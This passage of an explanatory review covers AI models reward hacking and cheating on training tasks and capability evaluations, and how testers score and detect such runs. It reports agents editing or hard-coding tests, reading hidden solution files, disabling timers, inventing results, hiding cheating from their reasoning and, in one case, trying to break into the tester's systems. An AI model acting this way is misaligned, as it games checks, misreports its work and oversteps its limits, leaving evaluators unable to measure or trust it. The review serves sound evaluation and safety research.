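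Removing about 190 cheats from the nearly 15,600 examples changed the outcome of the same reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles instead of almost none, although the loophole was open in both runs.

The two models probably had very similar ability when reinforcement learning began, since they had studied nearly the same worked solutions. The 96% hacking rate would have been a very misleading measure of that ability. It is harder to say whether the hacking model could still solve the puzzles at the end. Khalifa and colleagues report that as hacking spread, some models stopped producing correct solutions they had produced earlier, which they call unlearning. But they measured this with the loophole open, so the models may have lost the skill or just not been using it.

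They also tried to stop the hacking while keeping the cheats in the examples, and the results varied by method. When the training prompt strictly forbade changing the test, hacking fell below 20%, but the share of puzzles solved fell to zero. With a milder warning it settled near 40%. In another version, they reduced the reward for passing by cheating, and the share solved recovered and kept rising throughout training.

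The run with the reduced reward shows that the model could learn to solve the puzzles from the same starting point. The results under the strict prompt alone could reasonably suggest that it had cheated because it could not solve them. Forbidding a shortcut can disrupt the model's behaviour in other ways, so failure under a ban is weaker evidence of inability than it appears.

### Habits that carry over to other tasks

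Models that learned to hack on the number puzzles also cheated more on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. Khalifa and colleagues showed the models a few tests for each task and kept the rest hidden. Among Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's answers that passed the visible tests, the share of cheats rose from 4% before this training to 41% afterwards. The programming tasks were the same both times, so their difficulty cannot explain the increase.

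The models also cheated differently on HumanEval. They wrote code that returned the expected answers to the visible tests, whereas on the puzzles they had mostly learned to rewrite the test or the problem. They had apparently learned a general tendency to look for an easy way to pass, which fits the explanation that shortcut use is a habit. A loss of programming ability during the puzzle training could also have contributed, because the rate counts only passing answers and does not show how many tasks each model could still solve honestly.

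Some models learn to exploit loopholes less readily. The research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, and its *Investigating reward hacking* reports that reinforcement learning produced less hacking than expected. The group suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalize hacking from one coding problem to another. In EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiments, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models did generalize it, much more readily than Qwen 3. An estimate of how often models with the intended capability take a shortcut therefore has to come from models trained similarly to the one being assessed, because a rate measured on Qwen3-4B could be badly wrong for GPT-OSS.

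## Agents offered a shortcut on tasks they can and cannot do

An *agent* is a language model that works through a task in many steps, reading files, running code and using the results to decide what to do next. People often assume that an agent cheats because it cannot do the task. If that were usually true, agents would rarely cheat on tasks they can do and would cheat most on tasks they cannot. Several groups have tested this by offering agents shortcuts on both kinds of task.

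### Three data tasks with a planted shortcut

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents tables of numbers and asked them to predict one column from 50 others. Each agent could check its score on a public test set any number of times. The researchers planted a shortcut in the public test set but not in a second, hidden one, so a method that relies on the shortcut scores well on the public set and badly on the hidden one.

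In the first task, the rows come in groups of five from the same source, such as a user or device. Four are in the training data and the fifth is in the public test set. The number to predict is a weighted sum of the 50 columns, plus an offset shared by all rows from that source, plus noise. Linear regression can find the weights. The shortcut is to average the source's four training values, which also captures the offset. The hidden test set has only new sources, whose offsets can't be known.

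In the second task, each public test row has four near-copies in the training data with an identical target value. Regression can again find a real signal, but copying that value gives a perfect answer.

In the third task, each label is a coin flip, so no method can beat 50% on new data, and an honest agent would report that. An agent can get a higher public score only by fitting the public labels. It can see them in the file, but its instructions allow it to use them only through the scoring program.

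Two language models judged whether each submission was reward hacking. The rate of reward hacking was 82.5% on the first task, 72.5% on the second and 16.3% on the third. If agents cheated because they had no honest solution, the third task should have had the highest rate.

Inability is also an implausible explanation for the first two rates. Linear regression takes a few lines of code, and the agents' instructions gave fitting a linear model as a sample entry for the experiment log. The amount of data also varied. An honest solution does poorly with 100 rows, because there are only 20 sources, too few to work out 50 weights. With 100,000 rows there are 20,000 sources, and regression works well. Across all three tasks, cheating fell from 70.7% with the smallest tables to 47.9% with the largest, but cheating did not follow this pattern on the first task, where the shortcut remained the easiest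 way to get a high score.

The shortcut also gave a better score than any honest method could. In the first task, the weighted sum and the offset each account for about 40% of the variance, and noise accounts for the other 20%. If the total variance is 1, perfect regression leaves out the offset and the noise, so its typical error is √0.6, or 0.77. Averaging four training values leaves the noise in the test row (variance 0.2) and a quarter as much in the average (0.05), so the typical error is √0.25, or 0.50. The instructions asked for the lowest error, which an agent capable of both methods would get by using the shortcut.

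### How much of this was deliberate

The 16.3% is not directly comparable with the other two rates because the judges applied a stricter standard for what counted as a hack on the third task. Agents there often read the forbidden labels and used them to choose between models, but the judges counted this as a hack only if the submitted solution itself incorporated the leaked information. The judges also disagreed more on this task than on the others, with one finding hacks in 11.7% of runs and the other in 21.0%.

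On the first two tasks, a submission could count as a hack even if its code looked clean, as long as it did much better on the public data than on the hidden data. An agent that tried several standard methods and kept the one that scored best might therefore have "cheated" without realizing it. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly defines cheating on evaluations by what the evaluator intended, regardless of what the model understood. Such definitions are reasonable for deciding whether a score is valid, but they make the hacking rate a poor measure of dishonesty.

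Both judges found reward hacking in 681 runs. In 59% of these, the agent identified the shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid in its notes.

Half of the runs included an extra rule that gains from leakage, duplication or overlapping sources did not count as success. With this rule, the average hacking rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the largest drop, from 62.2% to 37.8%, while four of the seven agents showed no significant change. In pairs of runs where the agent hacked both with and without the rule, it explicitly called the method invalid in 26.5% of runs with the rule and 9.7% without it, but still submitted the result.

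### Harder games, more hacking

Difficulty does matter, though. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had five models play three puzzles at five levels of difficulty. To make the puzzles harder, they cut the number of guesses in the word game Wordle from six to two, added disks to the Tower of Hanoi, and shuffled the 15-Puzzle's tiles more. In every game, the model could cheat by finding a file that contained the solution or by exploiting a bug in the game's code.

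In all three games, most models hacked more often at harder levels. This overall trend is more convincing than any single rate, because the researchers ran only ten games for each combination of model, game and level. With so few games, a measured rate of 50% could reflect a true rate from about 20% to 80%.

But a level can be difficult here for reasons other than a model's lack of skill. Nobody can reliably win Wordle in two guesses, however good they are. The Tower of Hanoi takes at least 7 moves with three disks and 127 with seven, although the method is the same. A model that can carry out the method may still cheat to avoid the 120 extra moves. Models would hack more on harder levels if they cheat when they are unable to win, but also if they cheat when an honest win is unlikely or takes many moves.

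In another experiment, Roth and colleagues varied how hard it was to cheat at Wordle without changing the game. Their six setups ranged from telling the model where the solution was to encrypting it in a crowded directory. Hacking fell as the solution became harder to find. Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 read the solution file in every run when the prompt gave its location and in none when they had to look for it, though their skill at Wordle was the same throughout.

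Comparing models also gives little support to the idea that weak players cheat more. Across a wider set of games with a planted solution, OpenAI's o3 won 74% of the games in which it did not hack, and it read the solution in 29% of its runs. GPT-5.4-mini won 34% of such games and never read the solution. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 73% and read the solution in under 2% of runs. These win rates are not fully comparable, because if a model hacks the games it finds hard, its win rate is based on easier ones.

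### Searching for the answer after getting stuck

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes a similar pattern in more realistic work. The tasks were 20 changes that programmers had already made to three large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, so an agent might look for the finished code. Gui removed every copy of it, cut off the network, and let agents read the project code and propose a fix without editing anything. Nine models each attempted every task three times, for 540 runs.

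Agents typically began with honest work and searched for the answer when they stalled. They first looked through the project's version history for later changes. If that failed, some searched the underlying storage for deleted versions, then the rest of the machine for another copy of the code. These searches could not succeed in Gui's setup, but nearly every model tried them on some tasks. Agents did not search for the answer on two of the simplest tasks, correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a file-type label.

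Gui measured difficulty by how much the score varied between repeated attempts. Variation is low both for tasks that models always fail and for tasks they always solve, so the tasks where models searched most were mostly ones they solve some of the time. This is evidence against the view that searching shows complete inability, although a given run may well have been one of the failures.

Gui's baseline, Claude Opus 4.8, did almost none of this. Its only flagged behaviour was looking at installed packages on a task about a broken build, which Gui considers ordinary engineering. Difficult tasks therefore do not make every capable model search for leaked answers.

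Gui explains the searching as a learned shortcut. Developers often build training tasks from public projects and sometimes leave the later versions in place, so reinforcement learning rewards models for finding them. The models then keep looking even where there is nothing to find. This explanation is plausible and agrees with Khalifa and colleagues' finding that cheating learned on number puzzles carried over to programming. But Gui studied finished models and did not compare training with and without leaks, so we can't tell from the study where the habit came from. Gui also reports only which kinds of search each model made on each task, pooled over three runs. These data are too coarse to show how often a stalled agent starts searching.

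Agents that fail to solve a problem often don't cheat. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems, with the tests in a file that the agents could read and edit. On the 145 problems with clear, consistent tests, OpenAI's Codex agent failed to produce a proper solution 33 times. In 31 of those cases, it submitted an honest but wrong attempt. In one of the other two, it wrote the expected answers into its code, and in the other it used a rough rule that could not work in general.

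Claude Code, running an older Claude model, used such rough rules much more often, in 30 of the 145 problems. One program tried every possibility for small inputs and printed zero for large ones. Gabor and colleagues classify this as misaligned behaviour but accept that some people might see it as a best effort. It is probably better evidence of inability than most shortcuts, since the agent solved the part it could manage and guessed the rest.

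On the other nine problems, the tests either contradicted the problem or accepted only one of several correct answers. Codex wrote expected answers into its code on four of them. An agent could have understood these problems and still had no honest way to pass the tests.

### Closing the loopholes

The most direct test is to remove the shortcut. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) did this with 13 models on multi-step tasks such as cleaning data, tracing faults through service logs and making programs faster. Agents could cheat by reading answers left in nearby files, inventing intermediate results or editing the scripts that measured their work. A hardened version moved the extra files out of reach, protected the scripts, randomised some outputs and checked each step.

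Exploits fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. This may mean that the agents that had been cheating could do the tasks without cheating, depending on how Thaman measured success and how large a drop the study could have detected.

A program outside the agent's workspace recomputed the right answer, sometimes on hidden data, marked each run as a pass or a fail, and scored cheating separately. An agent that invented its results would usually fail this check, but one that copied a correct answer would pass. In one run, o3 found a file of precomputed answers and copied them, and Thaman counted the run as both a success and an exploit. The 83.2% therefore includes some successes obtained by cheating.

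Thaman reports that the 0.4-point drop in success is not statistically significant, but gives no margin of error. The sample sizes imply about 275 scored evaluations per model, or roughly 3,600 in each version of the benchmark. If these were independent, the 95% interval for the change would run from a fall of about 2.1 points to a rise of about 1.3. The true interval is probably somewhat wider, because many evaluations share the same underlying task.

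So the study would have detected a general drop of three or four points. It is much less informative about the runs that had involved cheating, because closing the loopholes removed exploits from only 5.7% of runs. If all of those runs had previously counted as successes, a fall of at most 2.1 points would mean that agents solved at least 63% of them honestly afterwards. If only half had counted as successes, the honest success rate could be as low as 13%.

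The level success rate is therefore only modest evidence that the cheating agents had the ability. A better test would rerun the particular tasks on which an agent cheated. Thaman reports one such case, in which o3 solved the same log task honestly when the file of precomputed answers was gone.

In the original version, o3 succeeded on 87.9% of tasks and cheated in 11.8% of runs. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 88.5%, and Thaman recorded no cheating by it. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest success rate of any model but cheated in only 0.8% of runs. Ranking these models' abilities by how rarely they cheated would therefore wrongly place Gemini 2.5 Flash above o3.

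Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits but the same opportunities to cheat. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models. The rate for o3 rose to 19.6%, and the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from zero to 1.2%, a change too small to be significant by itself. The harder tasks could still be solved honestly, but successful honest runs typically took 23 tool calls, compared with 12 on the standard versions.

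### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes the honest solution and leaves the shortcut, by changing the tests in ordinary programming tasks so that they contradict the instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. The agent is instructed to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so any agent that passes has cheated.

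GPT-5 passed 54% of the tasks in one set based on real software projects, all of which were impossible to pass without cheating. Any honest programmer would fail every task, however skilled, so the 54% rate does not show whether GPT-5 lacks the skill for this kind of work. It measures willingness to cheat combined with the skill to do it successfully. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

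On a set of shorter programming problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose prompt and 1% with a strict one, which told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. The prompts made no significant difference to scores on the original, solvable problems.

A model may sometimes take a shortcut because it misunderstands what the user wants. *ImpossibleBench* forbids editing the tests, but Gabor and colleagues point out that without that rule, correcting a wrong test would often be sensible. In *aleval do language models lie about reward hacking*, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 92.2% of impossible tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 80.6%, compared with 3.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini and GPT-5.4 always admitted what they had done, which the researchers take as a sign of confusion about the task rather than deception.

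Skill can even raise the measured rate of exploitation. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, gave models programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong. On average, models exploited the easy problems more often than the hard ones, probably because an exploit had to pass all the correct tests as well as the wrong one, which is much easier for a model that can solve the problem.

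### When agents may decline

An agent may cheat on an impossible task because it has no other way to finish. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested this by telling models that they could stop, or skip the part they could not do. One task required several pieces of work, including a summary of an article whose file was empty. Many models invented a summary. When the prompt allowed them to skip it, the rate of invented summaries fell below 3% for every model except xAI's Grok, for which it fell to 7%.

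The option was less effective on the programming problems with a wrong test. Averaged over the empty-file task and both sets of programming problems, it greatly reduced cheating by the OpenAI and xAI models, but made no difference to the other models or slightly increased their cheating. Zhong and colleagues found a similar split when agents could flag a task for a human and stop. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

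If an agent is given a way to report that a task is impossible and uses it instead of cheating, this shows that it can recognise an impossible task. Its earlier cheating therefore did not show that it was unable to tell a good test from a bad one. An agent that keeps cheating despite having the option may not have noticed the problem, or may have noticed it and cheated to pass anyway.

### Shortcuts taken at once and after a failed attempt

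Whether taking a shortcut is evidence about an agent's ability depends largely on what the agent did first. An agent that looks up an average without trying regression has not tested its skill at regression. Agents that can do regression may well do this as often as agents that can't. If so, by the Bayesian calculation in the first section, seeing it should not change our estimate of the agent's ability.

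If an agent works honestly, fails and then cheats, that is some evidence that it can't do the task, but most of the evidence comes from the failed attempt. The evidence would be nearly as strong if the agent had given up instead of cheating, as Codex usually did in Gabor and colleagues' experiment. Its strength depends on how long the agent tried, what feedback it had and whether the task was possible.

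Cheating after failure seems to be common. *Breaking Bad* (2026) links reward hacking to internal model activity that indicates a task is going badly. It compares models to students in an exam, who are more likely to cheat as things get worse but do not all start cheating at the same point. Zhong and colleagues found that letting agents resubmit after a failed test raised the average cheating rate across models from 33% to 38%. Most of the cheating therefore did not depend on the extra chances, though agents could also have run into trouble before their first submission.

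A model can start taking a shortcut because it is struggling, then keep taking it without trying the task first. Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier games. The models often played several games before they first read the hidden solution, but after that they nearly always read it again. A model might look for the solution file in the fourth game because it is losing, then open it at the start of the fifth. Someone who saw only the fifth game would see the model cheat without trying to play, and could not tell how well it had played the first three.

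An agent can also try the shortcut first and then do the task itself. In one of Gui's runs, a GLM model remembered that the real project contained a fix and tried to download it. It confirmed that the network was blocked, looked for later versions in the project's history, and found none. It then worked out a fix from the code.

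## How to score a capability test when the model cheated

A tester who catches an agent taking a shortcut, usually called cheating, still has to score the run. The right score isn't obvious, because agents often cheat on tasks they could have done honestly.

The choice of score usually changes the result by a few points at most. It mattered far more in June 2026, when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. Depending on how the same runs were scored, the model could complete software tasks that take a human expert about 11 hours or more than 270 hours.

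### What a time horizon measures

These figures are *50% time horizons*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task that a model should have a 50% chance of completing. Task length is the time a human expert needs, and the model is usually several times faster.

The test has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each of which takes a person between about a second and 30 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For the others, it relies mainly on experts' estimates of how long the task would take. The model attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails.

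METR (2026) explains the next step in a review of its own modelling assumptions. It fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon (the value of t at which the formula gives one half), and β sets how steeply success falls as t increases. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. For the confidence interval, METR repeats the fit on random resamples of the task families, tasks and attempts.

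The table shows the formula's predictions for three horizons when β is 0.6, roughly the slope implied by METR's figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

| 50% time horizon | Success on 1-hour tasks | On 8-hour tasks | On 30-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | 81% | 55% | 36% |
| 71 hours | 93% | 79% | 63% |
| 270 hours | 97% | 89% | 79% |

The last horizon is 24 times as long as the first, but the success rate on 30-hour tasks rises only from 36% to 79%. So rescoring a modest number of long runs can make the horizon many times longer.

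Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Even below 16 hours, a few tasks can have a large effect. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning research tasks.

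A horizon of 270 hours also assumes that the curve holds for tasks nine times as long as any in the test, and the curve does not fit perfectly even within the test. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 models with a more flexible curve. It found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, but rises fairly steadily outside that range. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

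### Three horizons from the same runs

METR counted a run as cheating if the model improved its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallowed. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. It cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software, although METR thinks prompts and task wording also affect the rate.

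| How METR scored cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the first result is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's. It is below the result for another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, which is at least 16 hours. The last result would put GPT-5.6 Sol far ahead of both, so which company appears to have the more capable model depends on the scoring rule.

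METR did not consider any of the three results robust. The highest is far outside the range that the test can measure. Dropping the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, so the resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The 11.3-hour result has the narrowest interval, but that interval only allows for chance variation in the tasks and attempts, not for the possibility that the model would have succeeded without cheating in some of the runs where it cheated.

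METR relied instead on scores from other benchmarks, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks. It concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

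That judgement seems reasonable, but it rests on weaker evidence than a working test would have given. The benchmark scores came from the developer, and the model could have cheated on those benchmarks too. Relying on a trend is also a poor way to detect a model that departs from it, and detecting such models is much of the reason for testing each new one. OpenAI had to approve METR's text before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

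Testers still need other evidence. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, it relied mainly on one research task and on Anthropic's answers in a questionnaire and an interview. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

### What each scoring rule assumes

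Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a set of tasks. It succeeds honestly in 40, fails honestly in 30 and cheats in the other 30. These numbers are invented, but they make the assumptions behind the three rules easy to see. The tester wants to know how often the model would succeed if it always worked honestly:

honest success rate = (honest successes + q × cheating runs) ÷ all runs

Here q is the share of the cheating runs that would have succeeded if the model had not cheated.

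- **Counting cheating as failure** sets q to 0. The score is 40 ÷ 100, or 40%.
- **Dropping the cheating runs** gives 40 ÷ 70, or 57%. This is the same as setting q to 57%, the success rate of the honest runs.
- **Counting cheating as success** sets q to 1. The score is 70 ÷ 100, or 70%.

Each rule therefore assumes something about whether a shortcut shows that the capability is missing. The first assumes that a model that cheated would always have failed without cheating, and the last assumes that it would always have succeeded. Dropping the runs assumes that cheating is no evidence either way. Harding and Sharadin's procedure is a version of this rule because it discards every output that was not an attempt at the task.

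We cannot tell from the 100 runs which assumption is right, because a cheating run doesn't show what the model would have done honestly. Every value of q from 0 to 1 fits the results equally well, so the data alone support only a range from 40% to 70%. Even 10,000 runs in the same proportions would give the same range. Narrowing it requires other evidence about q.

The width of the range is the share of runs in which the model cheated, including failed attempts to cheat. These attempts are included because the model might have succeeded if it had spent that time on the task, even though an automatic grader scores them as failures.

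METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) describes a research task on which OpenAI's o3 eventually cheated in every run. Its honest success rate on that task could be anything from 0% to 100%, and dropping the cheating runs would leave nothing to score.

Counting more runs as failures always lowers a simple success rate, but it can raise a time horizon. METR found that turning all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes would reduce its horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve would become steeper. Counting a cheat on a very short task as a failure could therefore make a model look better at long tasks. This means the 11.3 and 270 hours are not strict limits in the way that 40% and 70% are.

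### Why dropping runs misleads when cheating clusters on hard tasks

Dropping the cheating runs gives the model neither credit nor blame for them, but it changes the mix of tasks. Agents often cheat more on harder tasks, so the remaining runs are disproportionately on easy ones.

Suppose that half of the 100 runs were on easy tasks and half on hard ones:

| | Honest successes | Honest failures | Cheating runs | Success rate of honest runs |
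|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 35 | 10 | 5 | 78% |
| Hard tasks | 5 | 20 | 25 | 20% |
| All tasks | 40 | 30 | 30 | 57% |

The 57% comes mostly from easy tasks, but the model cheated mostly on hard ones. If it had done as well without cheating in those runs as it did in its honest runs of the same difficulty, it would have succeeded in about 4 of the 5 easy ones and 5 of the 25 hard ones. That gives 49 successes out of 100, so dropping the cheating runs overstates the score by about 8 points.

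Even 49% may be too high. If the agent works honestly until it gets stuck and then cheats, the cheating runs are the ones that were going badly, so honest runs on the same tasks overstate how often those runs would have succeeded without cheating. The estimate could also be too low if the agent habitually cheats on tasks where it recognises a loophole, including those it finds easy.

METR's curve accounts for task length, so honest runs on 10-hour tasks can substitute for cheating runs on tasks of the same length. This only works if there are enough honest runs at that length. Where GPT-5.6 Sol had no honest runs on long tasks, the curve was an extrapolation from shorter ones.

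### The case for counting cheating as failure

There are good reasons for METR's usual rule. Someone who asks for a faster program and gets one that fools the timer does not have a faster program, even if the model could have written one. The rule also avoids giving credit for an ability the model has not shown.

Not counting cheating as success also makes comparisons between models fairer. *Background*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, the part of NIST that tests AI models), points out that loopholes in effect penalise models that follow the intent of the instructions. If cheating counted, a developer could raise a model's ranking by training it to look for loopholes.

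The main objection comes from safety testing, where underestimating a model is the more serious mistake. Suppose a developer will add safeguards if its model succeeds in at least half of the runs on a dangerous task. With the invented numbers, counting cheating as failure gives a success rate of 40%, so the developer adds no safeguards. But if the model could have succeeded honestly in 20 of the 30 runs where it cheated, the true rate is 60%. Cheating has then made the model pass as safe, as deliberate underperformance might.

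Counting cheating as success can overstate a model's capability as badly as counting it as failure can understate it. It is better to choose the scoring method based on what the test is for. Someone choosing a coding assistant needs to know how often the model does the work, and counting cheating as failure gives roughly that. A safety decision depends on what the model could do, so the tester needs to consider the whole range between the two scores.

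### How often models cheat on capability tests

The range is narrow on many tests. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's old test records for cheating and divided it into *solution contamination*, where the model obtains information that gives away the answer, and *grader gaming*, where it exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring. Their cheating rates are the share of all runs that passed because of cheating.

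| Test | What the model has to do | Kind of cheating | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Find a hidden string by hacking | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real software bugs | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real software bugs | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's own version) | Exploit a known security flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

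On Cybench, GPT-5 downloaded a published walkthrough and searched it for text in the answer's format. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini was supposed to fix a bug that made a check fail, but it disabled the check instead. A model can pass some CVE-Bench tasks by making a server stop responding, and GPT-4o did this by flooding the server with random data instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability.

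All four rates are lower bounds because the search could miss cases. They count only successful cheating, and CAISI found that attempts were much more common. For example, every model tried to guess a Cybench answer at least once, and none succeeded.

Averages can also hide differences between models. Of five models tested on SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found grader gaming only in o4-mini, on five of the 498 tasks it attempted (1%). One percentage point is small, but it can change a close ranking.

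*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger figure. A team at Scale AI tested three of Perplexity's search agents on question sets whose answers were available on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. Blocking the site lowered accuracy by about 15% on the questions for which an agent had found a copy of the test, which were about 3% of the total. CAISI describes this as a drop in the models' performance, which makes it sound as if whole test scores fell by that much. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, a 15-point drop on 3.4% of the questions would lower the overall score by about half a point.

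The results also show why no fixed value of q suits every test. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, two of the agents answered every leaked question correctly, but they also got about 93% of the others right. They would probably have answered most of the leaked questions correctly without help, so counting those as failures would be a mistake. Humanity's Last Exam was much harder for the agents, and accuracy was over 10 points higher on leaked questions for one agent and 20 points higher for another. The agents would probably have gotten many of those leaked questions wrong without help.

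A model can find a leak without using it. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels: search results that reveal which test a question comes from, pages that reveal the question's context, and pages that contain the answer. Only the third lets the model copy the answer. A tester who treats all three as cheating will get a wider range of possible scores than necessary.

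### No clear trend with capability

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found higher rates in its cybersecurity tests, but it counted attempts as well as successes. In these tests a model has to find a hidden string by hacking a simulated system, within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that every model it checked tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

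| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI sees no clear trend in cheating rate as capability increases, and suggests that how developers train their models matters more. Five models from two companies are too few to rule out a trend, and the differences among the three OpenAI models could be due to chance. Still, AISI's finding agrees with the comparisons between agents in the previous section, so a tester can't use a model's cheating rate to estimate q.

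GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at an ordinary rate on this test, although its rate in METR's testing was the highest METR had recorded for a public model. The tasks, rules and ways of detecting cheating all differed, so the cheating rate on one test is a poor guide to how much cheating will affect another.

### Shortcuts that take skill

Some shortcuts are difficult themselves. METR describes a task in which o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its code instead searched the running scoring program for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned it. The code also disabled the step that the timer relied on, so the program appeared to take almost no time. Doing this requires good knowledge of how Python programs run and how graphics processors are timed, but it doesn't show that o3 could have written the fast program.

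A sensible record would score the original task separately and note any skill the shortcut required. Reading an answer from a walkthrough shows very little skill, and GPT-4o needed only one command to produce its flood of random data.

The distinction is harder to draw in cybersecurity, where the shortcut may itself be a hack. AISI once set up a task incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to break into AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt failed, but AISI says it could have worked against less secure systems. A plain "fail" would be the correct score for the task, but it would leave out the attempted break-in, which is the most important thing the run showed about the model.

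### Reading transcripts

All the scoring rules depend on knowing which runs involved cheating. Evaluators usually find out by reading the transcript, the record of what the model wrote and did. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs out of roughly 1,000, then has several people review those. A full evaluation takes at least one to two weeks.

Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. In AISI's tests, models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often left it out of their written reasoning. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases.

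Reviewers also miss some cheating. METR once compared two ways of detecting it on the same set of runs by an earlier Claude model: inspecting unusually high scores and having a language model read the transcripts. Together they found five real cases, but the first method missed two of them and the second missed one. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends using several AI reviewers and giving them the intended solution, which helped CAISI's own system recognise unintended ones.

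An undetected cheat counts as an honest success, which makes the bottom of the range too high. If 5 of the 40 successes counted as honest in the invented example were really cheats, the correct range would be 35% to 70%.

Transcripts give limited evidence about q. They may show that the agent had nearly finished when it cheated, or that it had been stuck for an hour. If the agent cheated at the start, the transcript contains no honest work to judge.

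### Closing the loophole and rerunning

The best evidence about q comes from removing the shortcut and rerunning the same tasks. If the model succeeded in 12 of the 30 reruns, the estimate would be (40 + 12) ÷ 100, or 52%. With only 30 reruns, the estimate could still vary a good deal by chance, but the tester would no longer have to assume a value for q. Han and colleagues did something similar when they blocked Hugging Face and retested the agents on the leaked questions.

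Telling the model not to cheat is easier, but it may not work. METR tried this with o3 on one task, using several wordings, and the model still planned to cheat in most runs. Clear rules are still useful because they define what counts as cheating. CAISI found that its CVE-Bench instructions did not tell models to use the specified flaw. It has since added that rule and a warning that models will fail if they take the server down some other way.

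Closing a loophole can also make the task harder. Cutting off the internet removes published answers, but it also removes software packages and documentation that a person doing the same job would use. A model that fails may have lacked a legitimate tool rather than the skill. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline, while its cybersecurity tests allow package installation and access to a list of approved sites. Evaluators still have to check successes for other loopholes.

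Reruns also take time, and AISI warns that faster release schedules could leave outside testers without enough time to check results properly. A tester can save time by rerunning only the tasks on which the model cheated, and only when the result would change a decision.

### Reporting a range

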